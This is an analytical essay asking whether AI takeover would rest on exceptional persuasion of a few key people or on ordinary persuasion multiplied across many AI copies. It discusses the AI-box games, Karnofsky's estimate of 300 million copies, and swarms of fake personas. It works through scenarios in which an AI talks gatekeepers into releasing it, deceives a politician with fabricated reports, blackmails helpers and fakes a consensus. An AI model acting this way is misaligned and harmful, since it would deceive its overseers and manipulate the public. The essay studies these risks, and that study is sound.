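# Persuasive skill or number of conversations: which kind of influence AI takeover arguments need

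## Two ways for an AI to have superhuman influence

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over decisions against people's wishes, and people can no longer reverse it. Experts disagree sharply about whether it could happen. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, are split. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the threat seriously, while Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous".

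An argument for AI takeover has to explain why an AI would seek power and how it would get it, and persuasion is part of the "how". An argument map of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, covers this in one premise, that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have the means to bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. That premise needs a mechanism because, as the forum post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* points out, an AI starts as a program on a computer and must somehow turn that position into command over a lot of physical resources. One obvious way is to win over people, who already have hands, passwords and legal authority. Even in the classic story that the post retells, where the AI designs its own proteins and orders the DNA by email, it needs at least one human whom it can pay,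 blackmail or fool.

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter to an AI seeking control, and says that a system that excels sufficiently at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". The six are intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. By social manipulation he means skill at modelling, manipulating and persuading individuals and groups. An AI with this superpower could recruit human supporters, persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action, and, if its developers had confined it to an isolated machine, talk its gatekeepers into letting it out.

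These tasks differ in whom the AI has to persuade. A gatekeeper is one particular person, who may be wary, while supporters could be almost anybody. A state might change course because its leader changed her mind or because ten million voters did. Readers of the book noticed this ambiguity early on. In the comments under *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, one participant pictured social manipulation as the ability to study an individual's internet activity and work out what to tell them. Another replied that there was nothing social about that, since it only meant finding one person's "pain and pleasure points".

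### One phrase, two claims

People now usually call this ability "superhuman persuasion". In a 2023 post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites his post among the warnings that prompted the research. Altman could have meant either of two things by the phrase.

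An AI has a superhuman effect per conversation if it changes a person's attitude or behaviour more than a human would when talking to the same sort of person for the same length of time. It has superhuman total influence if the changes across everyone it talks to add up to more than humans could produce. Neither claim implies the other. An AI could be the best persuader in history but speak to only one person a day, or it could be about as good as an average canvasser but run as a million instances, which are separate copies of the same model working at the same time.

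Authors often need both claims and switch between them without saying so. In the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an AI first wins over the head of an AI company, which takes skill at persuading one person. A few lines later, the company's chat service gives the AI access to almost a billion people, so its influence now comes from the number of conversations. A critic might well accept that the chat service would give the AI this reach but doubt that the AI could win over the head of the company.

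Chapter 3 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes different ways to be "super", as the guide *Superintelligence 5* explains. In chapter 6, he remarks that a collective superintelligence, made up of a very large number of human-like minds, might have the economic productivity superpower but lack the strategizing one. So a large number of minds might be enough for some tasks but not others. He does not say in that remark whether it would be enough for social manipulation.

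### Superhuman compared with whom?

The meaning of "superhuman" also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with random online workers and three more skilled groups: roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. On average, the AI systems were more persuasive than every group. This is good evidence that AI is superhuman in the sense of outperforming skilled individuals at persuading strangers through text.

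The donation experiment is no evidence about how AI compares with organisations. Its fundraisers came from a British firm, AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. An AI that beats each of these fundraisers in a single chat has not yet matched the firm. But an AI only as good as one of them might match it quickly, because it can hold many conversations at once. The median fundraising chat in the experiment took about ten minutes, so 10,000 instances could hold about 10,000 chats every ten minutes and would soon reach a veteran fundraiser's career total. A political party, a church or the advertising industry would be even harder to match than the firm, because it has members whom their neighbours already trust and decades in which to repeat a message.

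For social manipulation to count as a superpower, Bostrom asks for skill that is high compared with other agents, such as the people the AI is trying to influence. An AI could meet this test in a conversation with one gatekeeper and still have far less influence than the Catholic Church. *Superintelligence 8* summarises him as setting a stricter test, under which an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. His book applies that test explicitly to intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, but not to social manipulation.

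### The arithmetic of influence

A simple formula keeps the two claims apart:

total influence = people contacted × share who engage × average effect × share that lasts

An AI's reach is the number of people who engage with it. It equals the number of people the AI contacts, by sending a message or offering a conversation, multiplied by the share who reply or at least read. Researchers can get both figures from a platform's records or a campaign's own counts, and the share who engage is often small. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news however widespread AI becomes.

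The average effect is harder to measure, because people's answers drift for many reasons and because those who volunteer to hear an argument probably differ from those who avoid it. A randomised experiment with a control group addresses both problems. In the attitude experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant first rated a policy stance on three items scored from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned the participant to either a persuader or a control conversation, in which an AI chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards the participant rated the stance again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for where people started. Researchers give it in percentage points (pp), where 1 pp is one point on the scale. If both groups start at 50, and the persuaded group ends at 57 and the control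 group at 52, the effect is 5 pp, because ratings would have risen by two points without the persuasion.

An average effect of 5 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by five points, or that one person in ten moved by fifty and the rest didn't move. Neither case implies that 5% of people changed sides. The second would be far more useful to anyone looking for recruits.

The same logic applies to behaviour, but the measure is different. In their donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and recorded the percentage they donated.

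Researchers measure persistence, the share of the effect that lasts, by asking the same people again weeks or months later. If a gap of 5 percentage points has shrunk to 1, a fifth of the effect has lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues went back after five to ten months and found that most of the AI's effect on attitudes had gone. Some people never answer these follow-ups, so researchers also have to check that the drop-outs do not differ between the groups.

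Experiments like these measure the last two factors but provide almost no evidence about the first two. The participants had signed up for studies that paid about £12 an hour, and in the attitude experiments they typically talked for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues say such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

The table below applies the formula to invented round numbers. The total is measured in person-points, each equal to one person moved by one point.

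| Case | People contacted | Share who engage | Average effect | Share that lasts | Total (person-points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | 10% | 5 pp | 20% | 1,000 |
| Twice the skill | 10,000 | 10% | 10 pp | 20% | 2,000 |
| A thousand times the contacts | 10,000,000 | 10% | 5 pp | 20% | 1,000,000 |
| Perfect persuasion | 10,000 | 100% | 50 pp | 100% | 500,000 |

The result is proportional to each of the four factors, so a thousandfold rise in skill would increase it as much as a thousandfold rise in contacts. But skill has a ceiling. If people start at 50 on average, nobody can raise the average by more than 50 points. In the last row of the table, the AI has every advantage that skill could bring: everybody it contacts engages, everybody ends at 100, and nobody slips back. Its total is still only half of what the mediocre persuader achieves with a thousand times the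 contacts.

Ben Tappin, a co-author of the Hackenburg paper, makes this point empirically in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025). He argues that high-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens or hundreds of times as persuasive as average ones. This seems right for mass campaigns, which are his subject. But the ceiling in the table is a limit of the rating scale. A takeover plan may need somebody to break the law or betray an employer, and moving someone to 100 on a policy question does not bring them close to doing that. Exceptional persuasive skill might show up in acts like these, which the scale cannot measure.

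### What the formula takes for granted

The formula is a shortcut for a longer sum. Write d for the lasting change in one person, and w for the weight of that person, meaning how much a change in him or her matters to the outcome. Then:

total influence = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + … , with one term for each person contacted

The short formula follows if every weight equals 1. So it assumes that effects add up across people and that it does not matter which people the AI influences.

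Adding up the effects of individual conversations can misstate an AI's total influence in several ways. Someone the AI talks to may also sway her friends, which makes the true total larger than the sum. Or the friends may compare notes, realise that the same AI has been trying to influence all of them, and turn against it. An experiment on people who don't know each other would detect neither effect. Returns may also fall as reach grows, because the people who engage first are likely to be the most willing, and the ten-millionth person may be much harder to interest or persuade than the ten-thousandth. The total also doesn't show whether anyone has been persuaded enough to act. A hundred people who each feel one point warmer towards an AI add up to the same total as one person moved from 0 to 100, but only that one person would be useful to a plan that needs somebody to carry a parcel.

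The formula counts each person once, so it leaves out any effect of repeated conversations with the same person. It is hard to find out whether small effects build up over many doses. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can persist for up to a week. It also calculated that an experiment able to detect the accumulated effect of several doses of partisan media would need an unrealistic number of respondents.

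Equal weights are roughly right for a referendum, where every vote counts the same, but badly wrong for Bostrom's gatekeeper. If only one administrator can open the system, she is a key person, someone whose cooperation the plan requires. Her weight is enormous, and everyone else's is close to zero unless they can put pressure on her. A million friendly conversations with other people then add almost nothing, and the outcome depends on how well the AI can persuade her. If any of a thousand administrators could open the system, each of them is an interchangeable recruit, the weights even out again, and a modest persuader who can approach all thousand could succeed.

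The dispute over which kind of influence a takeover needs depends on these two assumptions. Someone who thinks a few key people would decide the outcome will reject equal weights and want to know how well an AI could persuade one resistant person. Someone who thinks ordinary skill is enough must believe that helpers are mostly interchangeable and that total influence keeps growing with the number of conversations. Someone could also doubt both assumptions, and think that the key people would resist persuasion and that everyone else would stop listening.

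## The view that takeover needs exceptional skill with a few key people

Those who think a few key people would decide the outcome worry most about an AI that could persuade almost anyone in a single conversation. Their best-known evidence is a game from 2002.

### The AI-box experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, thought that an AI much smarter than a human would talk its way out of a sealed computer, even if it could communicate only by text. People who believed that sealing it in would make it harmless often told him that they could always refuse to let it out. So he offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, with one person acting as the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could firmly resolve beforehand not to give in, and Yudkowsky would pay him if he held out.

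Yudkowsky's page about the experiment lists two games, one in March 2002 with $10 at stake and one in July with $20. He won both. He writes in a later essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, that people then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get them to release him. He played three more games on those terms, winning the first and losing the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

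The transcripts are secret because the rules forbid both players from revealing anything except the outcome, unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he expected readers to look at the winning argument and say it would never have worked on them. His only hint is that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way". Without the transcripts, it is hard to tell whether he found an argument that would move a real guard or one that works only in a game, such as telling the gatekeeper that a win for the AI would make the public take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

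They are still good evidence against the common belief that people who can't imagine being persuaded won't be. The first two gatekeepers had said they couldn't imagine even a far superhuman AI persuading them, and a human persuaded both. So there is little reason to trust someone as a gatekeeper just because they can't think of an argument that would move them.

The games are much weaker evidence of how often a real AI would succeed. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Yudkowsky won both games in which the gatekeeper had only $10 or $20 to lose, but just one of the three with thousands of dollars at stake. This fits the idea that people resist harder when they have more to lose. However, Yudkowsky thought the later players also differed in being merely curious, rather than convinced that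 they were immune. A real gatekeeper would have much more to lose than any of them.

Some of the rules favoured the AI. The gatekeeper had to keep talking and couldn't consult friends. If he asked for a week to think, the AI player could say that the week had passed. If he demanded a cure for cancer, the AI player could provide one, and it counted as real. Other rules made the AI's task harder than it would be in reality. Yudkowsky couldn't offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that he released the AI didn't count. A gatekeeper who accepted the blueprint for a nanofactory still lost only if he freely chose to let the AI go.

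Games between other players show how much these rules matter. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage claims to have won two games, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI. The AI player in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* lost after 2 hours and 20 minutes to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy. He said that the law forbade one test and that he had to check another with a colleague. But he had also given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and an AI with that much access might not need anyone to let it out.

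The sceptical forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* objects that the gatekeepers knew they were chatting with Yudkowsky and not guarding a superintelligence. It adds that prisoners generally can't talk their way out of prison. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a clever talker always escapes. But a prison has several guards, locked doors and a rule about who may open them, while the AI-box game leaves these out and depends on one gatekeeper's willpower.

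### Why a few people could matter more than millions

The argument for focusing on key people has three premises. First, power over the outcome is concentrated, so a gatekeeper, the head of an AI company or a head of state can do things that no number of ordinary supporters can. Second, the AI can't replace such a person with someone easier to persuade. Third, the AI may not get another chance after a failed attempt, because the target can report it and the developers can then shut the system down or retrain it. If all three hold, the AI needs to succeed nearly every time with the people it can't avoid, and a good average effect across many people wouldn't help it much.

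The first premise has some support. Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI 2027 forecasting scenario, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that very fast AI progress would leave no time for grassroots campaigns or safety laws. Whether the AI was safe would then depend on a company's leaders, its safety researchers and perhaps its other staff. He thinks that requiring companies to publish their safety arguments would raise the number of people checking their plans from tens to hundreds. Alexander is writing about who could prevent a disaster, but these are also the few people an AI would have to get past.

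The gatekeeper in the original story has become less important. Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", addresses the old question of how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone. According to the chapter's online resources, it also covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and how long it would need to gain a decisive technological lead, so their case for expecting defeat involves much more than talking to a gatekeeper. In his *Book Review*, Alexander finds the part about escape out of date. Around 2005, he recalls, people said that nobody would be stupid enough to let an AI use the internet. Developers have since routinely connected their systems to it.

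The key people today are more likely to be those who decide how much authority an AI gets. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of the leading AI companies would be unusually easy to persuade. Someone who expects AI to turn out badly is unlikely to end up running such a company, and people tend to think well of things they helped to create. The AI would only have to convince a leader that it was the benevolent machine he had hoped to build. The post also notes that one of these leaders has publicly shown interest in delegating to an AI chief executive. An AI in control of one company could hide spyware in the code that the company's models write, which runs almost everywhere, and build an intelligence network to rival a major spy agency's.

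The post doesn't test whether these leaders are easier to persuade, and a leader who trusts an AI still has a board and a security team that may not trust it. More fundamentally, the post's argument makes a few people more important but exceptional skill less necessary, because a moderately good persuader could win over leaders who are already inclined to believe the AI.

The same is true of an AI that is already someone's trusted adviser. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that wants a busy politician to believe, falsely, that a longtime aide is undermining her. The AI tells her so directly. Over the following month, her chief of staff also mentions the aide's absences, she reads a critical think-tank report that the AI fabricated, and she receives a flood of constituent complaints, some of them fake. When she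 asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI shows her the weakest counterarguments it can find. She has no particular reason to doubt the AI, because it has been right many times before, including once when she ignored its advice and her state paid $40 million for emergency repairs.

This scenario seems more realistic than one in which an AI has two hours at a terminal to persuade a guard who has sworn to say no. But very little of it depends on eloquence. The AI succeeds because it has been useful, controls much of what the politician reads, and has influenced the people around her as well. It also gets many chances, so no single conversation has to succeed. The post claims only that an AI could persuade people of "slightly crazy" beliefs, and expresses doubt that it could persuade them of far crazier ones. It is a separate question whether a series of such steps could take an AI from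 discrediting an aide to lasting control, and each step would give someone a chance to notice.

### The arithmetic of key people

Suppose a plan needs five named people, and the AI gets one attempt at each. Write p for its chance of winning over any one of them, and assume that the outcomes are independent, so that success or failure with one person doesn't change the odds with the next. Then:

chance of winning over all five = p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

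If an AI must persuade five people and each attempt is independent, a 50% success rate with each person gives it about a 3% chance of persuading all five. A 90% success rate raises that chance to about 59%, and even odds require a rate of about 87%. Yudkowsky's record of three wins in five, taken at face value, would give about 8%.

This is why exceptional skill matters so much in this view. In a mass campaign, doubling the average effect doubles the total. When a plan needs all five people, raising the success rate with each from 50% to 90% makes it about 19 times as likely to work. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* concludes that manipulation would not be an easy path for a misaligned AI to follow reliably. Unreliable persuasion would undermine a plan that needs all five people, though a mass campaign could still succeed.

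Allowing second attempts and substitutes changes the result a great deal. The table shows the chance of filling all five roles if every attempt is independent and a refusal has no consequences.

| Chance per attempt | One attempt per role | Two attempts per role | Ten candidates per role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.6% | 57% |
| 50% | 3% | 24% | over 99% |
| 90% | 59% | 95% | almost 100% |

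A persuader who succeeds one time in five but has ten candidates for each role does about as well as one who succeeds nine times in ten and has only one candidate. The case for exceptional skill therefore depends on the claim that substitutes don't exist, which one has to check for each plan. For example, an AI that needs a particular president has no substitute, but an AI whose plan would work with the president of any of ten countries has ten candidates.

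*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests, in its discussion of governments, that an AI could back several ambitious people at once who might each take over a country, and put more effort into those who make progress. Most would fail, but the AI would need only one to succeed.

The last two columns overstate the AI's chances if a refusal can expose the plan. Let r be the chance that a refusal leads someone to expose it, and suppose the AI keeps trying, with the same person or new ones, until it succeeds or is found out. Its chance of filling one role is p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × r). If half of all refusals lead to exposure, a persuader with a 20% success rate has a one-in-three chance of filling a given role and a 0.4% chance of filling all five. The chance of filling all five rises to 13% at a success rate of 50%, and to 76% at 90%. If nobody ever reports anything, r is zero and even a poor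 persuader eventually fills every role. Skill is valuable in this model partly because a persuader who rarely fails leaves few people who could expose the plan.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Someone who refuses once probably has a reason that will still apply next time, so a second attempt usually adds less than it does in the table. People's decisions also affect each other. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of persuading each of five people, one of whom is the head of a company. If her endorsement raises its chance with each of the other four to 80%, the chance of persuading all five rises from 3% to about 20%. If she refuses and warns the others, it falls close to zero.

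The rules for making the decision can matter as much as the AI's skill. If an AI has a 60% chance of persuading each member of a five-person committee independently, it succeeds about 8% of the time when it needs all five and about 68% of the time when it needs only a majority. Yudkowsky suggested versions of his game with a committee of gatekeepers, but left it to other people to run them. In one version, the AI could speak to each member secretly, and the member could report the conversation to the others. These versions would have resembled a modern AI company more closely than the game he played.

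### The right persuader for each listener

An AI might reach a success rate of 90% by combining the abilities of many existing persuaders, without any new power over people. Some people would follow a charismatic politician and others a visionary company founder, while others distrust both but believe nearly everything their favourite writer says. Alexander argues that a superintelligence could at least combine these styles. He suggests that readers who are sure they would never fall for a salesman's charm should think of someone they did fall for.

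Suppose there are five kinds of persuader, each of whom wins over a different fifth of the population and so has a success rate of 20%. An AI that could play all five roles and always chose the right one would persuade everybody, even though it would be no better with any given listener than the best human for that listener. If it chose correctly only 70% of the time, it would persuade 70% of people, and its chance of persuading all of five named people would be about 17%. If it chose at random, its success rate would be 20%. The most important skill here is therefore judging which approach will work on a particular person before the conversation goes wrong.

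This is a good argument that one AI could outperform any one human persuader. It is a weaker argument that the AI could persuade the key people in a takeover, because some of them may be impossible for any human to persuade to take part, and combining the abilities of every human persuader would not help with them.

It is also unclear how much of great persuaders' success came from skill, and *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that much of it came from their situation. Rasputin influenced the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their son, and people outside his influence eventually murdered him. Ordinary persuaders, too, often have something to give in return, such as money, status or company, which an AI doesn't acquire just by being intelligent. A son sends his mother flowers because she is his mother, and a chatbot that uses her exact words doesn't have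 that relationship with him. An AI may be able to copy a famous founder's manner without having his record, his company or his face. But these obstacles shrink if the AI has a good record of its own, and the post suggests that running a company or government very well could give an AI a lot of power over people without exceptional persuasive skill.

According to the post, tailoring a message to each individual also probably wouldn't work much better than sorting people into about a hundred profiles. If so, that would limit the gains from knowing everything about a target, but it wouldn't refute the argument about combining persuaders, since an AI that could convincingly play a hundred different people would have a far wider range than any human.

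### Has evolution left much room above the best humans?

The main argument for a low ceiling on persuasive skill is that evolution has probably optimised people much more heavily for persuasion than for mathematics, so it should be harder for a machine to surpass them at persuasion. For as long as people have lived in groups, those who could win allies and mates have tended to leave more descendants, and so have those who could tell when someone was exploiting them. The ability to prove theorems gave no such advantage. Listeners have adapted too. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that people have had 300,000 years to become sceptical of shamans and leaders, and compares the result to an immune system that is imperfect but filters out quite a lot.

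Alexander replies that the most charismatic humans are unlikely to be near the limit of charisma. He argues that charisma follows a bell curve, with a few extraordinary people such as Bill Clinton at the far end. If a law of nature capped charisma at their level, many talented people should be bunched just below the cap, as many athletes would be if nobody could run faster than 15 miles per hour. Instead a few people stand out, which suggests that the human maximum depends on how many humans there are. It would be a strange coincidence if it were also the maximum for any possible mind. A commenter paraphrases *The Problem*, an essay setting out the views of Yudkowsky's institute, as arguing more generally that people underestimate AI because they wrongly place skilled humans near the top of the range in most fields.

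The bell curve is a good reason to think that charisma could exceed Clinton's, but it doesn't show by how much, or what the extra charisma would achieve. Alexander notes that the speed of light is about ten million times the sprinter Usain Bolt's personal best, but nothing gets near it by running. Persuasion depends on the listener, who may limit what even exceptional skill can achieve. *Levels of superpersuasion* compares this to a chess program that is far better than any human but loses to a mediocre player because it is allowed only half its pieces. An AI that can only send words may similarly fail with someone who has decided not to act on them. Alexander only "weakly" predicts superhuman persuasion, and says that the AI 2027 scenario would not change much without it.

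The evolutionary argument also has weaknesses. Human persuasive ability evolved within the limits of one brain, one personality and one lifetime of experience, which don't apply to an AI. People's defences against persuasion developed against other people, who get tired, forget what they said last month and usually want something recognisable in return. Those defences may work less well against a patient AI adviser that has read all of its target's email. In at least some kinds of persuasion, the ceiling must be above the level of skilled professionals, because AI systems have already outperformed elite debaters and professional fundraisers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

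A takeover would require persuading people to do much harder things than change their minds about a policy or give to charity, and that kind of persuasion would be much harder to train for. A developer can measure whether a model changed strangers' minds about a policy, reward it when it did, and repeat this millions of times. Nobody has comparable data on persuading a head of state to give up control, so an AI would have to rely on what it had learned from persuading strangers, which might not carry over.

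## The view that ordinary skill is enough when multiplied

Those who think ordinary skill is enough would argue that an AI may never need to win over a head of state, which it may never learn to do if it has only practised on strangers. A million copies, each about as persuasive as a competent human, could instead recruit helpers, shift public opinion and influence the people around key decision-makers.

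### A population of copies

Holden Karnofsky gives a well-known version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He accepts that a superintelligence with Bostrom's superpowers could defeat humanity, but he argues that AI systems no more capable than people could also do it if there were a great many of them and they worked together.

His estimate of how many there could be relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations, while running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then:

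10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. For example, if running a copy took ten times as much computation, there would be only 30 million. But Karnofsky treats the estimate as a starting point, because the copies could earn money and rent more hardware, and might soon number in the billions.

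If 300 million copies of an AI each held ten-minute chats back to back, they would hold 43 billion a day, more than five for every person on Earth. Even 1% of them could hold over 400 million a day, so an AI that only wanted to talk to people would have little use for the rest. The number of conversations it could hold would no longer limit its influence, though the number of people willing to listen still might.

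Persuasion plays only a small part in Karnofsky's story. He says that by "defeat" he means AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not subtly manipulate them. Most of the AI copies he imagines would be doing research, making money, hacking and developing weapons. They would need human allies mainly to rent servers and buy property where people could not easily shut them down. The AIs might recruit these allies through deception or blackmail, or with an honest promise of better treatment once AIs are in charge. Almost anyone can rent a building, so an AI with ordinary skill could keep asking until enough people agreed. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs might threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

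So he gives a good reason to think that an AI could take over without exceptional persuasive skill, but no good reason to think that it would do so through mass persuasion. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". Without that assumption, the 300 million copies would be a large workforce but not an attempted takeover.

### More time with each person

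Beth Barnes makes a different case for ordinary skill in her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. She cites evidence that people are hard to influence. Political canvassing seems to have small effects at best, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. But she thinks a shortage of personal attention explains much of this. A canvasser has only a few minutes with each person, while a spouse has years and probably has far more influence, although good data on this are hard to find. If people talked to an AI every day, its influence might be closer to a spouse's than to a canvasser's, even if it was no more eloquent than either.

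Barnes describes two forms such an AI could take. One is a companion with a personality designed for its user. She would count it as moderately competent at persuasion if it had an even chance of forming an emotional bond with someone over some months, and then affected their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. The other is an assistant so reliable on everyday questions, where users can check its answers, that they also trust it where they can't. They might then let it decide which news they see.

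She gave each of these a 30% chance of becoming feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave only 15% to an AI that could get half the people it talked to to trust it above all their other sources, even though they knew it might be lying. She calls these numbers "very made-up", and they are now five years old, but it is reasonable to expect that an exceptionally persuasive AI would be harder to build than a likeable companion.

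Barnes points out that an AI doesn't have to persuade someone permanently if they come back before the effect wears off. Suppose that a weekly conversation moves someone by 5 points and that half of any change fades before the next one. The change would level off at 10 points just after each conversation and 5 points just before the next. Four weeks after a single conversation, less than a third of a point would remain. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which may be false, and researchers have found it very hard to measure how the effects of repeated doses build up.

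The effect of a small gain in skill can also grow as people pass a message on. If each person who hears it tells one other person on average, the number of new listeners stays the same each round. If each tells 1.1 others, that number is almost seven times as large after twenty rounds. Slightly better wording might account for the extra 10%, though growth can't continue at this rate once most of the receptive people have heard the message.

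Like Karnofsky, Barnes doesn't claim that mass persuasion alone would let an AI take over. She worries more about authoritarian governments that nobody can remove, or ideological groups that become too isolated to cooperate. She thought the threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as that from misaligned AI in general, but suggested that about a quarter of the catastrophes caused by misaligned AI might involve society-wide persuasion.

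### What parallel conversation adds

Broadcasters, parties and churches already influence millions of people, so anyone who holds this view needs to explain what a million AI instances could do that these organisations can't.

A broadcaster has to say the same thing to everyone and can't answer a viewer who objects. A priest or canvasser can answer, but only one person or a small group at a time. An AI can answer each person's objections while it talks to a million others. It could also adapt its approach to each person's age, politics or personality, but experiments have to show whether this separate kind of tailoring helps.

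Human persuaders also get tired. A volunteer is less patient at the fortieth door than at the first, and may not come back next week. An AI can stay equally patient at any hour and keep a relationship going for years. This would make Barnes's companion possible on a large scale, whereas no party could afford to pay people to befriend every voter.

An extra conversation also costs much less with an AI than with a human persuader. At $20 an hour, a human persuader costs more than $3 for every ten-minute chat, so 100 million chats would cost over $300 million in wages alone. To double its conversations, a party using human persuaders must also find and train twice as many people, while an AI can rent the extra computing power it needs.

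AI instances can also learn from each other. Suppose a fundraiser wants to know whether one opening line works better than another. If the true difference is one point and people's responses have a standard deviation of 25 points, she would need about 10,000 conversations with each line to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would take a typical fundraiser in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues two careers. Twenty thousand AI instances could hold that many conversations in ten minutes and then all use the better line. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute practice chats. She also pointed out a weakness in this kind of training, since what people say straight after a chat may not be what they really believe or what they will do a month later.

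This advantage depends on somebody collecting the results. Separate copies of a model don't learn from each other's chats unless a developer retrains the model on them or the copies have some way to share notes. A company could easily arrange this, but it would be harder for copies that were hiding what they were doing.

Copies of one model also have the advantage of consistency. A million of them can pursue the same goal for years while presenting it differently to farmers and to students. Human volunteers misremember the script, add their own opinions and sometimes resign in protest, and churches split over what their founders meant. Barnes thinks this loss of accuracy is one of the things that limit how far ideologies spread, and that persuasive AI could remove much of it.

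### Many voices around one person

The last advantage is that an AI can pretend to be many people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which Bostrom co-wrote, describes groups of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared objective in different words, and adapt to how people respond, with little human oversight. The agents could join several unconnected online communities, introduce the same idea in each, and like each other's posts until most people seemed to agree. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that people's opinions are changed more by what their peers seem to think than by evidence.

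A fake crowd is effective because it is often sensible to be influenced by a real one. Suppose you think a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and that each independent person who confirms it doubles the odds. After five people, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour, or about 97%. If the five are one source using five names, you should double the odds only once, which gives about 67%. If that source wants to mislead you, perhaps you should not change the odds at all. The mistake comes from counting the five separately, so none of them has to be especially convincing.

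Acting in large numbers could help an AI even when the outcome depends on a key person. An AI that couldn't persuade a minister directly might fill her inbox, her social media and her advisers' reading with people who all seem to agree. It might also remove an opponent without changing anyone's mind, by driving her out of public life. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe how thousands of AI personas could harass a politician or journalist with abuse that looks spontaneous, and the target might leave before anyone worked out where it came from.

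A fake crowd can also influence people who never see it. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, apply the idea to Africa, where about 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Many journalists, civil servants and politicians there are online. If they mistake an artificial consensus for public opinion, they may repeat it on the radio or act on it in office. But people offline hear the claim only second-hand, from a radio presenter or somebody they know, who may doubt it or leave it out.

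The evidence for this view is still mostly indirect. The best-known human attempt, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, was not very successful. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite it as an example of the limits of human-run operations, which are expensive and slow to adapt, and say that AI can help overcome them. But AI would fix the problem only if the cause was a shortage of labour. If most people never saw the posts because they had no interest in them, more and better posts might still reach only the same 1%. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement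 while AI supplies volume and translation.

In most of these scenarios, a human operator also chooses the goal. A swarm run by a government or political party could help people seize power, but this would be an AI takeover only if the AI systems ended up in control.

### Influence that nobody intends

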